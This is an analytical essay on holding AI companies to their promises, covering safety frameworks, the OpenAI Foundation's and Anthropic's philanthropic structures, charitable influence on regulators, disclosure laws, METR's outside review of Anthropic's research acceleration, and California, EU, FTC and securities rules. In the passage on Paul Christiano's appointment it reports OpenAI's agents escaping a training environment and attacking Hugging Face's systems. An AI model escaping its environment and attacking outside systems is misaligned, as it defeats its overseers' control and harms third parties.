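Vague promises protect a company because critics find it hard to prove it has broken them. A company that makes many specific promises gives critics more chances to show that it broke one. Suppose one company makes 40 specific safety promises and breaks four, while another makes five and breaks two. The first will have twice as many embarrassing headlines, although it kept 90% of its promises and the second kept only 60%. It may also be doing far more about safety. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had published no safety framework, so critics could not accuse them of weakening one.

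Ambitious promises can also do good before a company keeps them. Gull and colleagues cite an argument that talking about an aspiration is a step towards achieving it, because staff and outsiders can then hold the company to it. Anthropic, for example, says that its policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous questions about weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But members of Responsible Care also made ambitious promises, and their pollution fell more slowly than other companies', so an aspiration probably needs somebody to check whether the company is acting on it.

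How a lapse comes to light can be as informative as the lapse itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed several failures to follow it exactly. For instance, it had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the danger minimal and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which also made the deadline easier to meet. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the delay if Anthropic had not reported it. If critics punish a self-reported delay as severely as a broken promise that a departing employee reveals, they give companies a reason to stop reporting their own failures.

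## Philanthropic pledges: control, payment and influence

A promise to give money should be easier to check than a promise about safety, because somebody can count the payments. AI companies and their owners have made some very large pledges. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

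The size of these pledges is a poor guide to what they will do, though it gets most of the publicity. Outsiders can learn more from who controls the assets, what obliges those people to pay, how much they have already paid, and how much of that money goes to reducing the risks of AI.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The Foundation held about 26% of the business after the restructuring. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That total consisted of $140.2 billion in shares in the business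 and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. On these figures the Foundation is the largest charity in the United States.

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That is about 0.025% of its year-end assets, but the ratio is a poor measure of generosity because it compares a full year of grants with wealth that mostly arrived near the end of the year. The Foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, and had held its new stake for two months when the year ended. The $167 billion was also an estimate of the value of unlisted shares, which a charity can't easily use to pay grantees. The opening $14 million is no more useful as a base for comparison, since it gives a ratio of almost 300%.

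The 2026 figures are a fairer test. The Foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The commitments equal about 0.6% of its assets at the start of the year. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it, but the rule gives some idea of how much established philanthropies give. At that rate, the Foundation would pay out more than $8 billion a year.

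A new organisation has reason to start slowly, because it might waste a lot of money if it didn't first hire people who can tell a good project from a bad one. But if approvals continued at $1.5 billion a year, it would take almost 17 years to commit the $25 billion that OpenAI pledged in 2025 without giving a date.

It is harder to find out how much of this money is meant to reduce AI risk. The OpenAI Foundation's home page lists three programmes but gives no amounts for them: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. The projects the Foundation announced there between mid-August and late September 2026 concerned voice technology, health data, forecasts for small farmers and help for civil society. The resilience programme has its own announcement, but the programme's stated purpose is to support technical solutions for "maximizing AI's benefits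 and minimizing its risks", so even a published total would overstate the spending on risk.

A small share could still matter. A tenth of $1 billion would be $100 million, ten times what OpenAI offered outside researchers in grants while it had a Superalignment team. The Foundation could show how large the share is by publishing a figure for each programme.

### Nine directors out of eleven

For AI risk, the Foundation's power over the business probably matters more than its grants. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and both asked for conditions. Its 27 October 2025 memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, left the nonprofit in control. According to a statement from Delaware's attorney general at the time, the Foundation appoints the directors of the business. On questions of safety and security,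 those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order the company to halt a model's release.

The power to stop a launch can reduce risk directly, unlike a grant for Alzheimer's research, but only if people are willing to use it. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the business's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics of the restructuring published a year after the agreement. The same critics had already complained to Bonta in May 2026 that the boards' structure did not protect independent oversight.

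The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add another director who did not serve on both boards. It appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics think this looks like public relations, because it followed the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That objection seems weak, because meeting a deadline early is not a fault and an appointment made partly for appearances would still put a safety expert on the board. Their better objection is that the two directors who do not serve on both boards can ask awkward questions, but the other nine can outvote them.

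The overlap matters when the interests of the Foundation and the business differ, for instance over whether to delay a profitable model or fund a group that criticises OpenAI. It does little harm when directors are choosing between two medical charities. The Foundation's wealth adds to the difficulty. If its safety committee halted a launch and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation's shares would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. Directors who wanted to cure diseases would then have both a charitable and a commercial reason to let the launch go ahead. Selling some of the shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere would reduce this pressure.

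One argument for overlapping boards is that directors who also run the business know what it is building, whereas a board of outsiders may find out too late. Helen Toner has said that OpenAI's earlier board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But an outside director can also get information by attending the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The 2025 conditions give that right to Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and is the other director who serves only the Foundation.

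The *OpenAI Report Card* also alleges a pattern of self-dealing. Its main example is a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Such a contract can still be good value. An outsider would want to know whether directors with no stake in Cerebras approved it, and whether OpenAI compared the price with other suppliers' prices.

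On safety, the critics object that OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, most recently its preparedness team. They also cite a coalition called Not For Private Gain, which doubts whether the Safety and Security Committee has the staff and resources that the agreement requires. The number of closed teams is fairly weak evidence, because a company can move the work elsewhere, as OpenAI said it did with Superalignment's. The committee's budget would be much better evidence, because a committee with the legal power to halt a launch can't use that power well if nobody on its staff has time to examine the model.

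### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on 18 October, with 5% of the company's shares "subject to stockholder approval". The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, so the initial 5% would have been worth almost $90 billion.

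The size of the later steps is less certain. If each step is a rise of 50% of the baseline value, a company whose value had tripled would have passed four steps, and the fund could hold 13% of it. If each step is a rise of 50% over the previous step, the company would have passed only two, and the fund could hold 9%. In either case, the board could decide to add nothing.

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people. Its example is the labour market, where it has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs and thinks bolder measures may be necessary. A fund that grows with the company would have the most money if AI turned out to be very profitable, which might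 also be when displaced workers most needed help.

This flexibility means that fewer rules bind the fund. A charity must use its assets for charitable purposes and answer to public officials if it doesn't. An owner can normally rewrite the rules of its own LLC, unless it has given someone else the right to stop it. The fund's shares also remain under the control of the company that issued them until the fund sells them or gives them away. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

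It is also unclear whether stockholders have approved the fund. On 13 November an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), still described the 5% as a pledge. So did KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, which appeared after the shares had started trading. Approval is unlikely to be much of an obstacle, because the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote and could probably pass an ordinary resolution even if every outside investor opposed it. This makes the fund more likely to go ahead, but a vote in favour would be poor evidence of what other shareholders think.

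Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the offering, gives a better idea of who would control the fund. It states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be financially disinterested, generally elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust chooses four of the seven directors and the other three are elected by general vote. Existing trustees appoint new ones. If the board controls the fund, trustees with no money in the company will have chosen most of the people in charge of it, whereas most of the people in charge of OpenAI's Foundation also direct OpenAI's business.

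Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The directors it chooses have duties to Anthropic and its stockholders as well as to the public, so they are not free to run the fund as an independent charity would.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
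|---|---|---|
| **Assets** | About $167 billion at the end of 2025 | 5% of Anthropic's shares, once stockholders approve |
| **Legal form** | A nonprofit that controls the company | An LLC that the company owns |
| **Who decides** | 11 directors, nine of them also on the company's board | Not disclosed when Anthropic announced it |
| **Main outside constraint** | Charity law and the agreement with California's attorney general | Whatever terms Anthropic sets, and a board whose majority the trust elects |
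| **Payments** | About $41 million in 2025; several hundred million dollars in 2026 | No recipients named when Anthropic announced it |
| **Amount for AI risk** | One programme of three partly concerns it; the home page gives no figure | No amount in the announced terms |

Anthropic's founders and employees have made pledges separate from the company's fund. The seven founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, and about half of the employees have pledged shares through a scheme in which the company matches their pledges. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that these pledges and the fund would together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. A board, seven founders and many employees control those shares, and they may support quite different causes. The total is therefore useful for estimating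 how much charity Anthropic's success might pay for, but not for predicting what Anthropic itself will do.

These gifts cost shareholders something. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic's figures for prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for giving. But by Spence's test, the fund provides little evidence about how dangerous Anthropic's models are, because an equally valuable but careless company would lose just as much by giving up 5% of its shares.

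Anthropic announced the fund about a month before the company went public. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) noted that public reactions to AI were becoming more negative at the time. The announcement could therefore win goodwill from investors and the public, which can limit the damage if something later goes wrong. Waiting until December would have looked better to people suspicious of publicity, but it would have been much worse for new shareholders, because a company that plans to give away 5% of its shares ought to tell investors before they buy.

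Anthropic says in the announcement that it does AI safety and interpretability research itself because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for things that a business would find harder to justify, and Anthropic does not present it mainly as a safety measure. Readers can therefore tell from the announcement that the fund's size does not measure Anthropic's spending on safety.

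### Whether a company's structure changes what it does

Both companies argue that their unusual structures protect the public better than an ordinary corporation would. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* argues that AI could do harm on a scale that law and custom aren't yet ready to control, so the company needs governance that takes account of people other than its stockholders. Anthropic also believes that in most daily decisions, public benefit and commercial success don't conflict, and that they often support each other because effective safety research depends on building frontier models.

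*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Alphabet, Google's parent and an ordinary for-profit corporation. All three promise to benefit humanity and share the premise that AI matters too much to leave to corporate incentives. Lévesque argues that they nevertheless end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", mainly because building AI takes so much capital that every company has to satisfy investors, whatever its charter contains.

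The size of Anthropic's bills supports part of this argument. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. The $200 million for research on jobs is less than 0.3% of that. A company with such bills can't easily stop selling its best model, even if its directors are public-spirited.

"Any tensions" is too strong, though. A chip shortage may have been part of the reason Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, but nobody has shown that it was the whole reason. Three companies are also very few to compare, particularly when they compete with one another. If Alphabet and Anthropic behave alike, that might mean that structure makes no difference, or that Anthropic's caution has pushed Alphabet to be more careful. The comparison is stronger evidence that a public-benefit charter doesn't guarantee restraint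 than that it has no effect.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told the Associated Press in an interview for ABC News that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's offer because it was far more than their advisers thought the company was worth, even if they thought him a bad choice to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation might have had to consider other factors. This protection depends heavily on the directors. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, so a member of the public harmed by an AI model could not sue them on that basis.

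In the same report, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. That is a reasonable test of the philanthropic pledges too. Giving away shares in a rising company is easier than giving up a launch, and a company may well donate shares for years without revealing whether it would give up a launch.

### How charity can buy influence

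Gifts can also affect the people who are supposed to restrain a company. The best evidence comes from other industries. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), by the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi, matched grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies with the districts and committee assignments of members of Congress.

Bertrand and colleagues found that corporate foundations gave more to charities in a congressional district when its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. The companies' political donations followed the same pattern. Charities with a politician on their board were more than four times as likely to receive a grant as comparable charities without one. The researchers estimated that about 6.3% of corporate charitable giving had political motives. Most of the giving evidently had other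 purposes, but the political share was still about two and a half times what the companies gave through their political action committees. Voters are much less likely to notice a charitable grant than a political donation, which is fairly easy to look up.

The study can't show what the grants achieved, since a politician may welcome a new museum without changing their vote. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the same four economists and Brad Hackinen looked for effects in the comments that companies and nonprofits send to federal agencies about proposed rules. They found that a nonprofit was more likely to comment on a rule shortly after it received money from a company that was commenting on the same rule. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was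 closer to the company's comments.

A company may find nonprofits that already agree with it and give them enough money to hire someone who can write to regulators. Even if no nonprofit was paid to change its opinion, the regulator can be misled, because it may take a funded nonprofit's comment as an independent view.

To see how much this can matter, suppose an official thinks a proposed rule has an even chance of being harmful. Any nonprofit has an 80% chance of objecting to a harmful rule and a 40% chance of objecting to a harmless one. If five independent nonprofits object, the official should be about 97% sure that the rule is harmful. If all five have the same donor and would always take the same position, their objections count as one, and the official should be only about 67% sure. An official who doesn't know about the donor will still be about 97% sure.

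### Grants from AI companies

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI companies' grantees. The OpenAI Foundation's giving in 2025 shows why one would be worth doing. OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups in July, while the attorneys general were still considering its restructuring. Applications closed on 8 October, less than three weeks before the agreement with Bonta. In December the Foundation announced grants of $40.5 million to 208 organisations, which appears to account for nearly all of its giving that year.

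Nonprofits in California had been among the most active opponents of the restructuring, so some groups may have had to decide whether to criticise OpenAI and whether to apply for its money in the same few months. There is no evidence that any of them kept quiet to improve their chances of a grant. Many probably had no view on corporate governance and needed money for a food bank or a youth centre. A researcher could look for such an effect by comparing what applicants and similar groups said in public before and after the fund opened.

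The same problem could soon arise on a larger scale. KQED describes nonprofits preparing to expand in the hope of money from Anthropic's share offering. An organisation that expects a grant may avoid offending the donor before it has received anything. A pledge can therefore have some influence for years before the donor pays it. A vague pledge may influence more groups than a specific one, because more of them can hope to benefit.

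Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. This restriction is useful and goes further than many corporate donors have gone. But it would not have prevented most of what Bertrand and colleagues found, because the companies they studied were making ordinary charitable grants. Anthropic also remains free to spend its other money on politics.

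The fund's legal form could make any influence harder to detect. An American charity generally has to list its larger domestic grants in a public tax return, so researchers can match companies' foundations with their grantees. An LLC doesn't have to do this, and the charities it supports don't usually have to name their donors publicly. Anthropic could remove this difficulty by publishing the date, amount and purpose of every grant, and by telling grantees in writing that criticism of the company won't affect their funding. Critics could then check whether any grantee that criticized the company received another grant.

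### Advertising AI's benefits

Companies and their backers can also use good news about AI in political advertising. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. An allied group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million campaign that November to promote American AI and persuade Congress to adopt a single national policy for it.

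Much of this money did not come from AI companies, although people often describe it as theirs. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest backers of Leading the Future, is a venture capital firm with investments across the industry. Greg Brockman gave as an individual, though his giving may well reflect OpenAI's interests because much of his wealth depends on its success. It would be unfair to count his donations as a broken promise by the company or the Foundation, just as it would be wrong to credit OpenAI if he built a hospital.

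Other spending came from the companies themselves. Meta spent about $6.4 million in late 2025 on advertisements about the jobs that its data centres had brought to small towns, according to The New York Times. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. One might expect a company that takes the risk seriously to support more regulation, but Anthropic might also benefit from rules that it already follows and its competitors don't.

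These campaigns raise the same problem as the clinic projects. An advertisement about new jobs in Iowa can be accurate and still be irrelevant to whether Congress should require tests for dangerous capabilities. Experiments with single news articles suggest that such messages do little to weaken public support for regulation. But a campaign that changes no voter's mind could still influence members of Congress, who can see how much a group has to spend and may prefer not to become its next target.

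Measuring this would require knowing who paid for what. Super PACs have to name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofit advocacy groups such as Build American AI and Public First Action generally don't. Anthropic disclosed its $20 million gift itself. A viewer who sees a favorable film about AI and medicine from such a nonprofit usually can't find out whether a developer, one of its executives or an investor paid for it.

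## What outside testing, mandatory reports and penalties change

A law could make advocacy groups name their donors and AI companies publish facts they now keep private. It would achieve little if nobody read the disclosures, or if companies learned to meet the wording without changing anything else. Economists have studied the effects of such laws in other industries by comparing companies that must disclose with similar companies that are exempt.

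### Mine accidents in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a banking law, also requires listed companies that own American mines to include injuries and safety citations in their reports to investors. They must file a separate notice when they receive an imminent danger order, which is issued for an especially serious breach. The federal mine-safety agency already published this information on its website, so the act gave the public no new facts.

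The Dodd-Frank reporting requirement still seems to have made mines safer. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, with mines whose owners don't. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university where most of the researchers worked, puts the effect at about 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries. A conference version of the study gave about 11% for both. Mine operators report their own injuries, so some of the fall in injuries could reflect worse record-keeping. That is less likely to explain the fall in citations, because inspectors issue them.

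The pressure probably came from investors. When a danger order appeared in a company's financial filing as well as on the agency's website, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when it appeared only on the website. The safety gains came with a 0.9% fall in productivity relative to mines outside the law.

If AI works the same way, an incident report may do less in a state agency's archive than in a filing that shareholders read. But injuries are easy to count, and mining companies know a good deal about preventing them. Nobody has an equally good measure of how close an AI model came to causing a disaster.

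### Britain's carbon reporting law

Since 2013, UK-incorporated listed companies have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with a European register of emissions from individual sites, such as power plants and steel mills. They traced each site to its owner and followed the owners from 2009 to 2018. Companies under the UK law cut their emissions by about 8% relative to listed companies in other EU countries, with no significant change in their profit margins.

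As with the mines, the figures were already public, but anyone who wanted the total had to look up each site's figures and add them together. More than two-thirds of the companies under the law had also taken part in a voluntary reporting scheme. Downar and colleagues suggest that the obligation ended the remaining secrecy.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft of the same study estimated a reduction of 14–18%, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found about 16%. The 8% figure is probably the most reliable because outside verifiers had checked the emissions data from both before and after the law. But it covers only emissions from companies' own sites. A factory that replaced its coal boiler with purchased electricity would look cleaner on this measure, even if a power station elsewhere burned more fuel as a result.

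Environmental Finance's *Will mandatory carbon reporting drive change?* describes interviews with people who dealt with the law. The overwhelming majority, however, did not think it had changed how managers ran their companies. They may have missed an effect that came from many small decisions. Something else may also have caused part of the 8%, since British power producers faced an extra charge on their emissions in the same period.

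### Auditors in Gujarat

Compulsory reports can also be false. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator, so an auditor who reported honestly risked losing the customer. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan showed in 2013 that the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were usually higher.

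The researchers then ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less. The law required a report from every factory in both halves, but the experiment changed who chose and paid the auditor and whether anybody checked the auditor's work.

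### What a check does to the sums

A check can reveal faults nobody knew about, make false claims riskier, and let an honest company prove it is honest.

Suppose a safeguard has a hidden fault with a 2% chance of causing an accident this year, and an accident would cost the company $1 billion in damages. The expected penalty is $20 million. An outside test costs $3 million and has a 60% chance of finding the fault, which would cost $5 million to repair. With the test, the expected cost falls to $14 million: $3 million for the test, $3 million on average for repairs, and $8 million in expected damages because the test might miss the fault. A company that didn't know whether it had such a fault would expect to save money by testing only if it thought the chance of having one was above one in three. The public might want the test even if a fault were much less likely, because a company rarely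 pays for all the harm it does.

Suppose a company knows that its safeguard fails. Claiming that it works would bring in $30 million, and being exposed would cost $100 million. If outsiders expose one false claim in ten, the expected penalty is $10 million, so lying is profitable. If a tester with good access raises the chance of exposure to one in two, the expected penalty rises to $50 million and lying loses money. Doubling the penalty without adding the tester would raise the expected penalty to only $20 million, which is still less than the $30 million gain.

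The same test is useful to a company whose safeguard works. Suppose customers believe the claim only if a company agrees to be tested and to lose $100 million if its safeguard fails. If the test wrongly fails 2% of good safeguards, an honest company expects to lose $2 million and will agree. If the test fails bad safeguards half the time, a company with a bad safeguard expects to lose $50 million and will refuse. This depends on the test being accurate. If it wrongly failed 40% of good safeguards, the honest company would expect to lose $40 million and would refuse too.

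### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, tests frontier AI models and reviews companies' claims about them. In August 2026, Anthropic gave it access to internal data so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for risk because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix each new model's faults.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and saw data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and worked from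 records and interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Access made a real difference to this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models made that much harder to believe. Outsiders can also help to discount the claims of excited staff. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence,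 because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also checked the published claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

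METR therefore found that the public report had understated the acceleration, although its wording was literally true on the company's central estimate. A reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" might have assumed a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. METR, an outsider, could see how much the phrase left out because it had both versions.

The understatement was somewhat relevant to Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, badly framed staff survey.

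An outsider can reasonably give Anthropic some credit for letting METR compare the two versions, which would have been unwise for a company that wanted only praise. The episode is also a reason to be more suspicious of the company's other carefully worded statements.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, and METR could disclose the removals and whether the conclusions depended on the removed material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic's reason was that such information could speed up other developers.

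Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and new capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public therefore still can't compare Anthropic's safety showcases with the computing power it gives to safety. The same lack of information made OpenAI's 20% promise hard to check.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

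Anthropic's stated reason is a weak answer to Byrne's request, because a confidential copy would be much less likely to reach competitors. A committee could still leak it, and its members may lack the expertise to use it. A government body with technical staff, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, might be a better recipient.

For now, people outside Anthropic can learn METR's conclusion but have to trust METR for much of the reasoning, which is still much better than trusting the company alone. Other outside work lets people compare developers. For example, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a ranking of companies' safeguards in July 2026.

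### California's SB 53

Anthropic chose to invite METR in, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power.

Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if somebody is in imminent danger. It must also send the office regular summaries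 of the risks from models it uses internally, so state officials should learn about some dangers before a launch.

The law also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

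That maximum is very low for companies of this size. If a false claim is worth $30 million, a company would have to commit more than 30 violations before the fines exceeded its gain, even if the attorney general caught every one. A finding that the company had lied about catastrophic risk would presumably hurt it much more than the fines, because it would lose customers and recruits. The law's main effect may therefore be to produce an official finding that other people can act on.

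SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties by requiring a company to follow its own framework. But the company writes the framework, so it can choose lenient terms, and it can change them later if it publishes the new version with an explanation. If a company weakened a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, the attorney general could enforce only the weaker version.

An early dispute shows how much a framework's wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied with the law. No fine under SB 53 seems to have been made public since,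 so it remains unclear how strictly California will interpret a company's own framework.

### Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

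| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to report a serious incident** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Promptly; an official code of practice sets deadlines by severity | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
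| **Who enforces it** | State attorney general | European Commission | State attorney general |

The European fine can be much larger. A company with $40 billion in annual turnover could owe $1.2 billion, enough to outweigh the gain from most false claims if the Commission had a reasonable chance of discovering them. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company for giving it misleading information. It has had these powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it uses them.

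### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The laws on frontier AI contain little about clinics or schools. American consumer law covers a much wider range of claims, because it forbids unfair or deceptive practices in almost any business. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, opened an investigation in the summer of 2026.

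On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, an agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards. A person familiar with the subpoenas told Curi that they also covered marketing materials.

If that detail is right, the FTC will be able to compare what the companies told consumers with what their staff knew. The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes on a reasonable consumer, so a literally true statement can still be deceptive. But a subpoena is only a request for evidence, and the agency has not announced that either company broke the law.

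The FTC's penalties are also weaker than they look, because it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order against the practice and then seek more than $50,000 for each later violation. State officials often have broader powers. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their consumer laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

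### What a share listing adds

When a company sells shares to the public in the United States, buyers can sue if the registration statement contains a materially false statement or is misleading because it omits a fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of shares and the price falls by 10% because a safety claim in that document turns out to be false. The buyers could claim about $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

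Anthropic has faced this liability since its November 2026 offering. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's assessment came out while the company was preparing to list. Once listed, a company must publish regular financial reports, and investors who sue over its later statements generally have to show that it misled them knowingly or recklessly.

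In a 2024 case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, the Supreme Court ruled that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, but a half-truth can. A company that says nothing about its security tests may therefore be safe, but it may break the rule if it announces nine successes and conceals a disastrous tenth result, which is close to what selective disclosure usually means.

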